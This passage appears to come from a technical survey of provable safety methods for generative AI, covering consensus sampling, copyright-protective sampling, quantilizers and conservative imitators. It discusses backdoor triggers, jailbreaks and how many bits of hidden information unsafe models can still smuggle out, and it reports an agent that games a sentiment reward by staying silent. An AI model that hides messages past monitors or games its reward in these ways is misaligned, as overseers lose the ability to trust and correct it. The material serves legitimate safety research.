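For larger s, Kalai and colleagues prove that for every set U of unsafe outputs, the probability of returning an output in U is at most R times the average probability of U under the s safest models. Using the method doesn't require specifying U or knowing which models are safe. Suppose three of five models would each produce a harmful output once in a billion times and the other two would always produce one. With s = 3 and R = 10, the probability of returning a harmful output is at most one in 100 million.

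The proof extends the argument for s = 1. Each round returns y with probability equal to the average of the s smallest probabilities for y. This is at most the average probability that the s models safest on U assign to y. Summing over U shows that the chance of a round returning an output in U is at most the average risk of those s models. Over R rounds, the chance is at most R times that average.

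A designer might choose s > 1 because with s = 1, one bad model can make the method abstain every time by giving zero probability to everything the other models would write. Kalai and colleagues show that if more than half of the models are safe, the chance of abstaining after R rounds is at most (1 − Δ/s)^R, where Δ is the largest overlap within any group of k − s + 1 safe models. With three models, two of them safe and overlapping by 0.2, this bound is 0.9^R, or 35% after ten rounds and 4% after 30.

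They also prove that no rule achieves a better tradeoff between abstaining and the worst-case ratio. In the example with s = 1 and an overlap of 0.2, a method that always answers can't guarantee a ratio below 5. A better sampling rule therefore can't fix low overlap, which is a problem with the models themselves. A later version of the paper adds small experiments with artificial distributions and image generation.

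Another result describes how much control the bad models keep over the output. The output is distributed as if someone had drawn R answers from the safe models and the bad models had influenced only which one was returned, if any. A choice among R + 1 options can carry at most log₂(R + 1) bits of hidden information, which is about 3.5 bits for ten rounds (R = 10). Over 100 prompts, this adds up to as much as 346 bits.

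Kalai (2025), in a talk also called *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, points out that the guarantee is useful only against harms that are extremely unlikely under a safe model. If a jailbreak (a prompt meant to get around safety training) has a 5% chance of working on today's models, multiplying that risk by ten leaves hardly any protection. Some jailbreaks also work on many models at once. The method is better suited to backdoors, which make a model misbehave on a secret trigger, because an attacker would have to plant the same trigger in more than k − s of the models.

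### The copyright algorithm behind it

Consensus sampling extends a method for preventing language and image models from copying their training data. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, split the training data in two so that each copyrighted work appears in only one half, and train a model on each half. For every output, they take the lower of the two models' probabilities, then divide by Z, the sum of these lower probabilities, so that the results add up to 1. Every output is therefore at most 1/Z times as likely as it is under either model, including the one trained without a given copyrighted work.

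In one of their examples, two models each reproduce a different memorized text half the time and otherwise behave identically. The lower of each memorized text's two probabilities is zero, so the combined model never produces either text. The overlap is 0.5, so every other output becomes twice as likely as under either model alone.

Their method splits the data so that one of the two models is guaranteed to be safe for each work, a guarantee that consensus sampling lacks in general. If a work may appear in up to m training examples, splitting the data into m + 1 parts ensures that at least one part doesn't contain it. An imitator's designer could use the same trick against a few corrupted demonstrations. It would not help with an error that both models make, such as a wrong guess about a situation that appears in neither half of the data.

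The researchers tested a version with a threshold on image generators. It draws images from a model trained on all the data and rejects an image if that model gives it more than 2⁵⁰⁰ times the probability that either model trained on half the data does. They added enough copies of two pictures to make up about 2% of the training set. The method rejected 3.5% of the samples, and none of 2,000 images from the filtered model was a copy.

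This result's guarantee allows an image to become up to about 2⁵⁰¹ times as likely as under the model that never saw it. That can still rule out copying, because Vyas and colleagues estimate that a model would produce a given small picture by chance only about once in 2⁷⁶⁸⁰ attempts. Such a factor would be useless for a quantilizer, because a one-in-a-million action has a probability of about 2⁻²⁰, and the guarantee would not limit how likely that action could become.

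### How much language models overlap

Vyas and colleagues also trained pairs of language models on separate parts of a large collection of web text. At each token, they measured the logarithm of the largest ratio between the combined model's probabilities and those of either original. This averaged 0.228 bits for models with 350 million parameters and 0.508 bits for models with 125 million, which correspond to a typical overlap per token of about 85% and 70%. The combined models predicted text slightly better than the originals.

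An overlap of 85% sounds high, but it shrinks quickly over a long answer. If the larger models disagreed by the average amount at every token and the minimum rule applied token by token, the results would be roughly:

| Length of answer | Overlap | Rounds needed to answer half the time | Ratio to the smallest probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 0.21 | 3 | 2.4 |
| 50 tokens | 1 in 2,700 | 1,900 | 1,350 |
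| 100 tokens | 1 in 7 million | 5 million | 3.7 million |

The overlap of whole answers could be higher. One model may give a higher probability to the first token of an answer and the other to the second, and these differences partly cancel when the method compares whole answers. Kalai and colleagues add that a good model keeps to a style once it has started, so two models with different punctuation habits need not diverge further with every sentence. They still call low overlap a crucial limitation, and cite these experiments as evidence that even harmless models may overlap very little. The models in the experiments were small, and the larger pair overlapped more. Vyas and colleagues say this trend needs testing on larger models.

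The test is also hard to apply to models that write out hidden reasoning before they answer, because the probability of the final answer is a sum over every line of reasoning that could lead to it, which nobody can calculate exactly. Vyas and colleagues had the same problem with their image generators, which produce a picture through many intermediate steps, so they applied the test to the entire sequence of steps. For a reasoning model, that sequence would be thousands of tokens long, so the models' distributions would overlap little.

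The guarantee covers only one answer at a time, so splitting a long task into short answers doesn't solve the problem. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) proves that a model can meet the copyright definition and still enable verbatim copying, and notes that the definition gives no guarantee over many prompts. The ratios multiply over a plan made of several answers, as they do when an agent quantilizes each step separately.

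### Ways to increase the overlap

Models overlap more easily when there are few acceptable ways to answer. Two models choosing between "yes" and "no" overlap a great deal unless they disagree, and the same can hold for chemical formulas or short factual answers. For longer outputs, Kalai and colleagues suggest steering all the models towards one "canonical" distribution. This could be the output distribution of a small model too weak to hide anything harmful, with large models giving it short hints or checking its answers.

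Checking answers can raise the ratio as much as quantilizing does. If the small model produces a valid proof once in a million attempts, keeping only valid proofs makes each of them a million times as likely, including any that carry a hidden message. A quantilizer with q = 10⁻⁶ allows the same increase.

Training models to agree also conflicts with the reason for using several. Kalai and colleagues expect models built by different groups with different methods to fail more independently, but such models tend to overlap less. Training them all on the same data with the same method raises the overlap but also makes them more likely to share an error. When overlap is high, the method will therefore answer often, but its answers may still be unsafe.

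A designer can also accept more risk by multiplying the acceptance probability by up to 2^L. This makes abstention much rarer but raises the guaranteed ratio to 2^L·R, which is about 10,000 when L = 10 and R = 10.

### Removing abstention

Cui, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI*, ran simulations to measure how often consensus sampling abstains. They built the safe models' probabilities from the outputs of small Qwen language models on safety tests, and altered them to represent unsafe models. Across 8,000 repetitions, consensus sampling abstained 72% of the time when safe models were in the majority and 83% of the time when the unsafe models coordinated. In the second case, most of the answers it returned came from unsafe models.

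That last result is consistent with the theorem. Cui and colleagues count an answer as safe if a safe model wrote it, whereas the theorem limits the probability of a harmful answer. An unsafe model can write a harmless answer that the safe models would also have written, and consensus sampling is designed to accept such answers.

Their alternative never abstains. If all R rounds fail, it returns one of the answers it has already rejected. In the simulations, safe models wrote 83% of its final answers when they were in the majority and 68% when the unsafe models coordinated. Its risk is at most

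R × (average risk of the safe models) + (1 − Z)^R × (risk of the fallback answer).

Cui and colleagues treat the second term as negligible because it shrinks exponentially as R grows. But the fallback operates exactly when consensus sampling would have abstained, which happened in about 70% of their simulated runs. Some model often assigns a rejected answer very low probability, and returning that answer gives up the ratio bound. This variant therefore can't supply a safe base for a quantilizer unless the overlap is high enough that the fallback is almost never needed.

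### From agreement among models to a bound on the human

Kalai and colleagues compare the output with the safest models, not with a human, so a ratio bound relative to the human requires an assumption that connects the models to the human's probabilities D(y). With s = 1, it is enough that for every answer y, at least one model gives y a probability of at most D(y). Consensus sampling then returns y with a probability of at most R·D(y). If the lowest model probability for y can be as high as c·D(y), the bound becomes c·R·D(y).

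One model could satisfy this alone only by matching the human exactly, but different models can supply the low estimate for different answers. Take again the human who chooses among three plans:

| | First plan | Second plan | Third plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| First model | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Second model | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Lower of the two | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Both models are wrong, but the lower of their probabilities never exceeds the human's. This assumption is weaker than realizability, which requires the exact demonstrator to be on the list, and it needs no prior or posterior weights. With s > 1, the same argument needs s models that do not overstate each answer's probability, so protecting against forced abstention requires a stronger assumption.

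The assumption fails for any answer to which every model gives too high a probability. If a human would never choose a certain plan and every model gives it a probability of 0.01, their overlap includes the plan and each round has a 1% chance of returning it. This can happen even if no model is malicious, because they may all have learned from text that leaves open what a person would do in an unfamiliar situation.

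An experiment by Cohen and colleagues suggests that a language model can overestimate how likely odd behavior is in this way. They trained an agent to play a teacher in written conversations and rewarded it when a simulated student replied in a positive tone. A KL limit kept the agent close to Mixtral, an open language model. Even under the tighter of two limits, which roughly corresponds to behavior that Mixtral would produce once in 22,000 conversations, the agent learned to give many empty replies. The researchers had no count of real conversations, but they doubt that one in 22,000 would contain a teacher who repeatedly says nothing. They attribute the overestimate to a predictor's inability to rule out simple behavior in unfamiliar situations, which could affect every model in a group.

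### Whether a few models can replace the top set

The Bayesian top set is impractical to compute, and the obvious substitute is a handful of trained models. Cohen and colleagues warned that such a group must cover all the relevant modes of the posterior. A mode is a cluster of similar models that explain the demonstrator's record well, and two modes can fit the same record but make different predictions for situations it doesn't contain.

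Suppose all the recorded driving took place in dry weather. One mode might predict that the driver slows down on ice, and another that the driver keeps the same speed. If every training run ends in the second mode, the models agree and their overlap is high, so consensus sampling returns the wrong action without abstaining. Including one model from the first mode would be enough to make that action unlikely.

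Random sampling is a poor way to find that model, even if training could draw models in proportion to their posterior weights. A model with a weight of 0.001 would appear in only about one in 200 groups of five, and a group would need about 3,000 models to have a 95% chance of including it. The top set, with a suitable α, would certainly contain it.

Real training doesn't draw from the posterior, and networks trained in similar ways tend to share errors, so adding more of them may not reach a missing mode. A designer could instead search for disagreement, for example by training models to fit the demonstrations while predicting something different elsewhere. That would make the lowest probability more cautious and reduce the overlap, but the designer would still have no counterpart to the α/w bound on the chance of losing the correct model.

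### Why a model's stated uncertainty is not enough

A single language model can also abstain in words, by writing "I don't know" or attaching a confidence of 60% to its answer. This would avoid running several models. Benchmarks such as AbstentionBench measure whether language models decline to answer when they should, but even a perfect score would not establish a ratio bound.

A stated confidence usually concerns whether an answer is correct, while a ratio bound concerns whether a human would have given it. These can differ because people may often make a certain mistake, or may never think of a certain correct solution.

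A well-calibrated confidence is accurate only on average. If a model is right on 99% of the answers it gives with 99% confidence, about ten of every 1,000 such answers are wrong. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 could select exactly those ten if their errors gave them the highest scores. The stated confidence also doesn't limit the probability that the model gives to any particular harmful answer.

Consensus sampling ignores such statements and uses the probabilities with which the models produce their answers, which can lead to the opposite decision. If two models are each certain of a different answer, their overlap is zero and the method always abstains, although neither model alone would express any doubt. If two models instead spread their probability evenly over the same 100 plans, each is very unsure which plan will come next, but their overlap is 1 and the method never abstains. Answering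 is the right decision if the human also chooses evenly among those plans, and it gives a quantilizer 100 plans to choose from.

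## Quantilizing over an imitator that can ask

Most trained imitators give some probability to actions that the human would never take, and an optimizer built on top of one can find them. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen et al., 2025) studies the usual safeguard, which is to reward a language model for good answers while limiting KL(π‖M), the divergence of the trained policy π from the base model M it started from. The base model only predicts what people write, so staying close to it should keep the trained model's behavior close to human behavior.

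That inference has a gap, because KL divergence doesn't obey the triangle inequality. Ordinary training makes KL(D‖M) small for the human D and the imitator M, and the limit makes KL(π‖M) small for the agent π, but together these don't bound KL(π‖D). If the human never takes a certain action and the imitator takes it one time in 200, an agent that copies the imitator exactly has a divergence of 0 from the imitator and an infinite divergence from the human.

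### Why more demonstrations barely help

One might hope that the gap closes as the imitator sees more of the human. Theorem 1 of the paper shows that for an ideal Bayesian imitator it hardly does. This imitator averages the predictions of every computable model of the human, and each extra bit of program length halves a model's prior weight. The proof goes as follows:

1. Take any model of the human and add an instruction to stop imitating once some event E has happened and to pursue a near-maximal score from then on.
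2. If the instruction takes Δ bits, the altered model has at least 2^(−Δ) times the prior weight of the original.
3. Until E happens, the two models make identical predictions, so no demonstration can separate them.
4. Doing this for every model gives the altered models together at least 2^(−Δ) of the total weight.
5. When E happens for the first time, the imitator therefore gives every sequence of actions at least 2^(−Δ) times the probability that the score-maximizer would give it.

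The KL divergence from the score-maximizer to the imitator is then at most Δ bits. Δ covers the code for the score, the code that recognizes E, a number that sets how high a score to aim for, and a fixed overhead. If Δ were 20 bits, the total divergence would be at most about 14 nats (the same quantity in natural logarithms), whether the agent maximized its score for ten steps or ten million.

The human's past behavior doesn't appear in this bound. The agent can imitate faithfully until something simple and new happens, then use its whole KL budget. More training data uses up the simple events, but extremely slowly. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that goes to infinity. Their proof uses events of the form "the clock reaches step T", since some enormous numbers have very short descriptions.

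The fifth step limits a ratio, not just an average, so it also applies to quantilizers. A quantilizer with q = 2^(−Δ) can behave like the score-maximizer every time. With Δ = 20 and q = 0.1, it could raise the chance of the switch only from about one in a million to one in 100,000. That is much safer, but the switch is still infinitely more likely than with a human who would never make it.

Limiting total variation distance, the largest difference between two distributions in the probability of any set of plans, would be worse. A limit of 0.01 lets the agent, one time in a hundred, follow a plan that no human would ever follow, even if the base distribution is the human's own. The paper proves that under such a limit, only actions that maximize the estimated score become more likely.

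### The silent teacher

The Mixtral experiment tests part of this argument on a real language model. The agent plays a teacher talking to a student, also played by Mixtral. A sentiment classifier scores each of the student's replies from 0 to 1, and these scores set the agent's reward. The conversation ends at 256 tokens.

The researchers first tried the usual fixed KL penalty per token, but had trouble tuning it. Once the agent found a strategy with a high enough reward, the penalty no longer constrained it, and a penalty large enough to prevent this stopped the agent from learning anything. They replaced the penalty with a policy network that keeps the divergence from Mixtral over the whole conversation within a budget of 10 or 20 nats.

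An empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns a reward of 0.5. With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to stay silent so that the student would too. The first few silences used much of the budget, because Mixtral assigns low probability to a silent teacher. Later silences used little, because Mixtral predicts that a silent conversation will stay silent. The agent also switched from double to single spacing, which fitted more rewards into the 256 tokens. With 10 nats, the budget was too small for the change of spacing, and the agent produced silence less reliably.

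The total divergence budget matters more than the divergence allowed per token. Doubling the length of the conversation with the same total budget halved the divergence allowed per token, but empty replies were about as frequent as before with 10 nats and more frequent with 20, because more of the conversation came after the switch.

GPT-3.5 Turbo compared pairs of transcripts. Each cell gives the share of comparisons won by the first system named, with a 95% confidence interval:

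| Comparison | Better | More complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 10 nats against plain Mixtral | 15.3% ± 4.1 | 29.0% ± 5.1 |
| 20 nats against plain Mixtral | 11.3% ± 3.6 | 4.0% ± 2.2 |
| 20 nats against 10 nats | 17.7% ± 4.3 | 14.3% ± 4.0 |

More optimization made the teacher worse and simpler. But the judge was a fairly weak language model, and the experiment used one base model and one reward. The results include only three training runs per budget, and the researchers discarded a fourth 10-nat run in which the agent had learned much less. Cohen and colleagues also concede that they did not test the claim that high-scoring policies tend to be simple, and silence is simple for reasons other than its score.

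A 0.1-quantilizer never diverges from its base by more than log 10, or 2.3 nats. To use a full budget of 10 nats, a quantilizer would need a q of about one in 22,000, and to use 20 nats it would need a q of about one in 485 million. The experiment is good evidence that language models leave room for odd, simple behavior, but it provides little evidence about how much of that room a moderate quantilizer would use.

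### A limit at least as strict as the human's own

The conservative Bayesian imitator repairs the KL limit, and the proof takes one line. While the correct model is in the top set, M(a) ≤ D(a) for every action, so

log( π(a)/M(a) ) ≥ log( π(a)/D(a) ) for every a, and therefore KL(π‖M) ≥ KL(π‖D).

Any policy within a given budget of the imitator is then within the same budget of the human. Models that switch to maximizing a score after some event no longer help the agent, because if one of them is in the top set, the correct model is there too, and the imitator uses the lowest probability that any model in the set assigns. Cohen and colleagues sum up the new principle as "Don't do anything I mightn't do".

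The repair can make the limit impossible to meet. If the models in the top set disagree completely, the imitator assigns every action probability 0, and any policy that acts diverges infinitely from it. Cohen and colleagues therefore let the optimizer decline to act and, ideally, ask a human.

Even a KL limit to the real human is not very strict. Suppose the human follows a harmful plan once in a million times. A budget of 10 nats lets the agent follow it about 76% of the time. The limit fully rules out only plans that the human would never follow. A 0.1-quantilizer over the human's own distribution would follow the harmful plan at most once in 100,000 times. A cap on the probability ratio is therefore worth having even when the imitator underestimates the human's probabilities.

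Both kinds of limit restrict the agent to things a human might do. In a LessWrong thread on the paper by Cohen and colleagues, one commenter objected that the scheme fails once somebody wants a task done that the human couldn't do. Another argued that a person can sensibly reward a win at chess or a cure for malaria even if that person would never have tried the steps towards it. The paper accepts much of this. It aims for performance somewhat above human level without catastrophes, and offers no route to the best possible performance.

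### Asking as one more outcome

Cohen and colleagues mention quantilizers only as related work, so we derived the extension to them ourselves. The imitator's probabilities M(a) sum to m, which is less than 1 if its models disagree. The only change we make to the base distribution is to add "ask the human" as an outcome with the remaining probability θ = 1 − m. The probabilities then sum to 1, and a quantilizer can sample from the distribution as usual.

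The quantilizer raises no outcome's probability by more than a factor of 1/q. For every action that the agent picks itself,

Q(a) ≤ M(a)/q ≤ D(a)/q.

The human may also take action a when asked, which adds Q(ask)·D(a) to its probability. With this included, the probability of any action is at most (1/q + Q(ask)) times the human's own. For q = 0.1, the factor is at most 11 instead of 10. The same factor bounds the expected cost relative to the human's, provided that asking doesn't change how the human acts.

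A designer might delete the "ask" outcome and rescale the rest to add up to 1, especially if nobody is there to answer. Like redrawing until the imitator gives a plan, this multiplies every M(a) by 1/m. If the imitator would ask 90% of the time, a 0.1-quantilizer then raises the factor from 10 to 100. Quantilizing the rescaled distribution with q gives exactly the same behavior as quantilizing the original with q·m and ranking "ask" last, so the 0.1-quantilizer in this example is equivalent to a 0.01-quantilizer on the original distribution. The effective q shrinks further as the models' predictions differ more.

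In a simple approximate version, the agent draws ten candidates from the imitator, some of which may be "ask", and picks the one with the highest estimated utility. It can pick a plan a only if a is among the ten, and the probability of that is at most ten times M(a), so the factor is again at most 10. If all ten candidates are "ask", the agent has to ask. Replacing "ask" candidates with fresh draws until there are ten real plans would be equivalent to rescaling.

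### When the agent has to ask, and when it can stop

The agent's own actions can have a total probability of at most m/q. If m is smaller than q, the rest has to go to asking, so

Q(ask) ≥ 1 − m/q.

With m = 0.05 and q = 0.1, the agent asks at least half the time, no matter how much the utility estimate penalizes asking. This is useful for safety because disagreement among the models forces a query without anyone setting a threshold.

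If m is larger than q, everything depends on where "ask" comes in the ranking. The table shows the probability of asking for q = 0.1:

| Total probability m of the imitator's own actions | Imitator's own query probability | "Ask" ranked last | "Ask" ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.1 |

In the second row, the top set is so divided that the imitator would ask half the time, but the quantilizer never asks. This can happen if unfinished runs are given a utility of 0, an option that Cohen and colleagues mention because it encourages the optimizer to act whenever it can. Even a realistic estimate of their utility could have the same effect, because asking yields whatever the human would normally do, which is average by the human's standards, and a quantilizer has better candidates.

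The bound still holds, because the correct model is still in the top set and no action's probability exceeds 1/q times the human's probability of taking it. But the posterior changes only when the human answers, so if the agent never asks, its models will always disagree as much as they did at the start. If one wrong model rules out a good plan, the agent will never be able to use that plan.

At the other extreme, if the utility estimate overvalues the human's answers, the quantilizer can ask 1/q times as often as the imitator would. With q = 0.1, it could ask once in ten steps where the imitator would ask once in a hundred.

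A designer can avoid both problems by making the decision to ask independent of the utility estimate. The agent first asks with probability θ, and quantilizes the rescaled distribution only if it didn't ask. Its probability of picking action a is then at most m · (M(a)/m)/q, which is M(a)/q. The factor of 1/m that made rescaling dangerous cancels because the agent uses the rescaled distribution only with probability m. The bound on the sum of cubed query probabilities should also carry over, since its proof relies on the agent asking with the imitator's probability θ, not on what the agent does when it doesn't ask.

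This rule stops the ranking from influencing the current query, but not later ones. The quantilizer may still favor plans that lead to situations where the models agree, or where the human is likely to give a particular answer.

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) uses a different method to keep the optimizer from making this decision. Its agent maximizes reward and has one or more trusted mentors. True rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior also allows for rewards as low as −L. After a long run of good rewards, the agent has little to gain from trying anything new and, as far as it can tell, much to lose. When the best value it can expect falls to −1 or below, a mentor acts instead. Otherwise the agent acts, planning as if no mentor will ever take over, so by its own calculations it gains nothing by avoiding a handover.

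The expected number of these handovers over the agent's lifetime is at most (L/(1 − γ))·ln(1/w), where γ is the discount factor and w is the prior weight of the true environment. The mentors also take over at random times so that the agent can learn from them. Under the paper's schedule, with γ = 0.99, these random takeovers still occupy about 70% of the time after a million steps and about 4% after a trillion.

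In return, the optimizer is never the first to cause an event E if L is at least 2^(K(E)+C), where K(E) is the length in bits of the shortest program that recognizes E and C is a constant that nobody has calculated. If K(E) is 30 bits, L has to be at least a billion even if C is 0. With γ = 0.99 and w = 2^(−100), the bound on handovers is then about 7 trillion.

If L is 1,000 times the required minimum, this guarantee covers the first 36 occurrences of the event. After that, nothing limits how often the optimizer causes it, so the guarantee is not a ratio bound. A mentor who does something harmful once in a million steps would use up this protection in about 36 million steps. The guarantee is strong for events the mentors never cause, although Ebtekar and Cohen point out that the agent might build a successor without the same restraint, and that the agent isn't computable as it stands.

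Raising L makes the agent more cautious and less useful. An earlier pessimistic agent, which michaelcohen described on the Alignment Forum, had the same problem. A commenter there noted that he had admitted an agent pessimistic enough to be trusted might defer to its mentor forever.

### Long plans

For a single decision, then, quantilizing over an imitator that can ask works well. Plans are harder. If the imitator asks with probability 0.01 at each step, it finishes a plan of n steps without help with probability 0.99ⁿ. A quantilizer over whole plans can raise that by a factor of 1/q at most:

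| Steps in the plan | Chance that the imitator finishes unaided | Least probability of asking, with q = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 0 |
| 300 | 0.05 | 0.51 |
| 1,000 | 0.00004 | 0.9996 |

Even an imitator that needs help only once in a hundred steps leaves a quantilizer with almost no complete 1,000-step plans to choose from. To avoid forced queries at that length, the query rate has to be below about 0.23%. Discarding unfinished drafts and trying again doesn't solve this, because it takes about 23,000 drafts to get a finished one, and the ratio of the imitator's probabilities to the human's can rise by the same factor.

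The agent can hand the whole plan to the human whenever a draft runs into a question. Before quantilizing, each resulting plan is then at most twice as likely as it would be if the human wrote every plan, but the human writes more than 99.99% of them. Alternatively, the human can fill in only the missing step and let the imitator continue, which takes about ten answers per plan. The ratio of a plan's probability to its probability under the human can then grow by a factor of 1.01 at each step, or up to about 21,000 over the whole plan. A 0.1-quantilizer raises that limit by another factor of ten.

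Both difficulties depend on the number of steps times the query rate. When that product is 10, as here, the scheme either exhausts the human or loses its guarantee. When it is 0.1, the imitator finishes nine plans in ten without asking, and filling in the gaps adds at most about 10% to the ratio. Learning can bring the product down to this level, since the imitator asks less often as it rules out wrong models, but the query rate has to fall before the quantilizer can plan that far ahead.

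If the agent quantilizes each step separately with q = 0.1, it never has to ask, because m is 0.99 at every step, far above q. But the factors of 1/q multiply across steps and reach 10 to the power 1,000. To keep the total factor at 10, the designer would have to set q to 0.9977, which lets the agent discard only the worst 0.23% of its options at each step.

Dividing the plan into stretches doesn't help either. If the agent can make no complete plan more than ten times as likely as the imitator does, its probability of finishing unaided is at most 0.0004, ten times the imitator's 0.00004, however it makes its choices. Choosing among whole plans also makes better use of a given limit, because the agent can apply the entire factor to the few decisions that matter most.

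A plan fixed in advance can't react to what happens, so in practice the agent would choose among policies. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilizing to policies in a finite Markov decision process, an environment with finitely many states in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. It replaces the quantilizer's unknown cost with an unknown penalty in the reward. The resulting policy needs only the current state as input, and with ordinary discounting it can use the same rule at every step. The post also gives a polynomial-time algorithm, so computation isn't the main difficulty with long plans.

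### States the human would never have reached

A quantilizer favors unusual plans, so it will often end up in unusual situations, where the theorems about the imitator may not all hold. The most important one, that the correct model stays in the top set, still holds. Cohen and colleagues state it for the histories the imitator itself produces, not those the demonstrator would have produced. The proof needs each answer to follow the correct model's probabilities in the situation where the agent asks, and the decision to ask to depend only on the past. How the agent got there and why it asked don't otherwise matter. The limit of α/w on the chance of losing the correct model therefore applies to a quantilizer too, and so does M(a) ≤ D(a).

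But the assumption behind it becomes harder to satisfy, because the correct model has to be right about the human everywhere the agent may go, including places the human has never been. As with the driver on ice, if every model on the list makes the same wrong prediction about a rare situation, the agent won't ask when that situation arises.

The theorem about query rates does not carry over automatically, because a quantilizer that ranks asking last can keep the query probability θ at 0.5 forever, which makes the sum of cubed query probabilities infinite. The bounds on whole histories don't carry over either, because they assume that a step raises the ratio by a factor of at most 1 + θ, while a quantilized step can raise it by a factor of 1/q.

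The inequality may also give little protection in a strange state, because it compares the agent with what the human would do there, and the human may do badly. Suppose a plant operator would reach a dangerous pressure only through six unusual choices in a row, each with probability 0.1, and would then make a disastrous mistake one time in five. Starting from normal conditions, the operator causes the disaster with probability 0.2 in a million. A 0.1-quantilizer over whole plans causes it with probability at most 2 in a million. A 0.1-quantilizer applied separately at each step can make all six choices and then the mistake with certainty, while staying within ten times the operator's probabilities at every step.

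Quantilizing over whole plans avoids this problem because the bound depends on both how rarely the human gets into trouble and what the human does once there. If the agent asks halfway through, the human has to act in a situation that someone else created. Ebtekar and Cohen raise the same concern about their mentors, who have to be safe even after other policies have acted.

### The schemes compared

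The table lists what each scheme bounds and whether a quantilizer's cost bound follows from it. In the last column, "yes" means the probabilities of the agent's own actions stay within a known multiple of the human's.

| Scheme | What it bounds | Main assumptions | Query cost | Does a quantilizer's bound follow? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KWIK learning (Li and colleagues) | Error of every prediction, at most ε | Truth among the hypotheses | N − 1 for N hypotheses without noise; order (N/ε²)·ln(N/δ) with noise | Yes, after subtracting ε from every estimate, which removes rare actions |
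| KWIK with k mistakes (Sayedi and colleagues) | Number of mistakes | Truth among the hypotheses, no noise | At most (k + 1)·N^(1/(k+1)) | No, any mistake may be the harmful one |
| Abstaining on strange inputs (Blanchard and colleagues) | Mistakes, and abstentions on clean inputs | Clean inputs from a fixed distribution | Order d·T^(1−α) on clean inputs, for T^α mistakes | No |
| DAgger (Ross and colleagues) | Average loss | Limited loss per step, environment that restarts | Labels for every step of training | No |
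| Active imitation (Judah and colleagues) | Regret | Deterministic demonstrator, simulator, realizability | Order T·log(T³/ε) labels | No |
| Selective sampling (Sekhari and colleagues) | Regret against the demonstrator's most likely action | Realizability, clear preferences | Grows with the eluder dimension and 1/ε² | No, it copies only the most likely action |
| Avoiding catastrophe (Plaut and colleagues) | Added risk η of catastrophe | Local generalization, learnable policy class | Query rate falls as T^(−1/(4n+2)) | Only an additive version, (D + η)/q |
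| Delegative reinforcement learning (Kosoy) | Regret, with traps | Advisor takes only safe actions | Depends on the number of states and hypotheses | Not needed if the assumption holds |
| Prior-weight vote (Kosoy) | Influence of harmful hypotheses | Deterministic demonstrator, harmful hypotheses weigh at most ε | Order log(1/ε) + ε/δ | No, a harmless wrong model can decide |
| Conservative Bayesian imitator (Cohen and colleagues) | Every action's probability, at most the human's | Realizability, α well below w | Finite sum of cubed query probabilities; 1.5% of steps in a simulation | Yes, 1/q |
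| Ensemble thresholds (Menda and colleagues, Hoque and colleagues) | Nothing proven about rare actions | Networks disagree when wrong | 2% to 48% of steps in robot tests | No |
| Conformal thresholds (KnowNo and its successors) | Average error rate | Calibration data match later use, or frequent feedback | 5% to 60% of steps in tests | No, the errors can be the harmful cases |
| Consensus sampling (Kalai and colleagues) | Risk, at most R times that of the safest models | For each answer, enough models that don't overstate the human | Abstains with probability (1 − Z)^R if one model counts as safe | Yes, R/q |
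| Golden Handcuffs (Ebtekar and Cohen) | First occurrence of simple events | Safe mentors, true environment in the prior | Order T^(2/3)·log T steps, plus a fixed number of handovers | No, only for events the mentors never cause |
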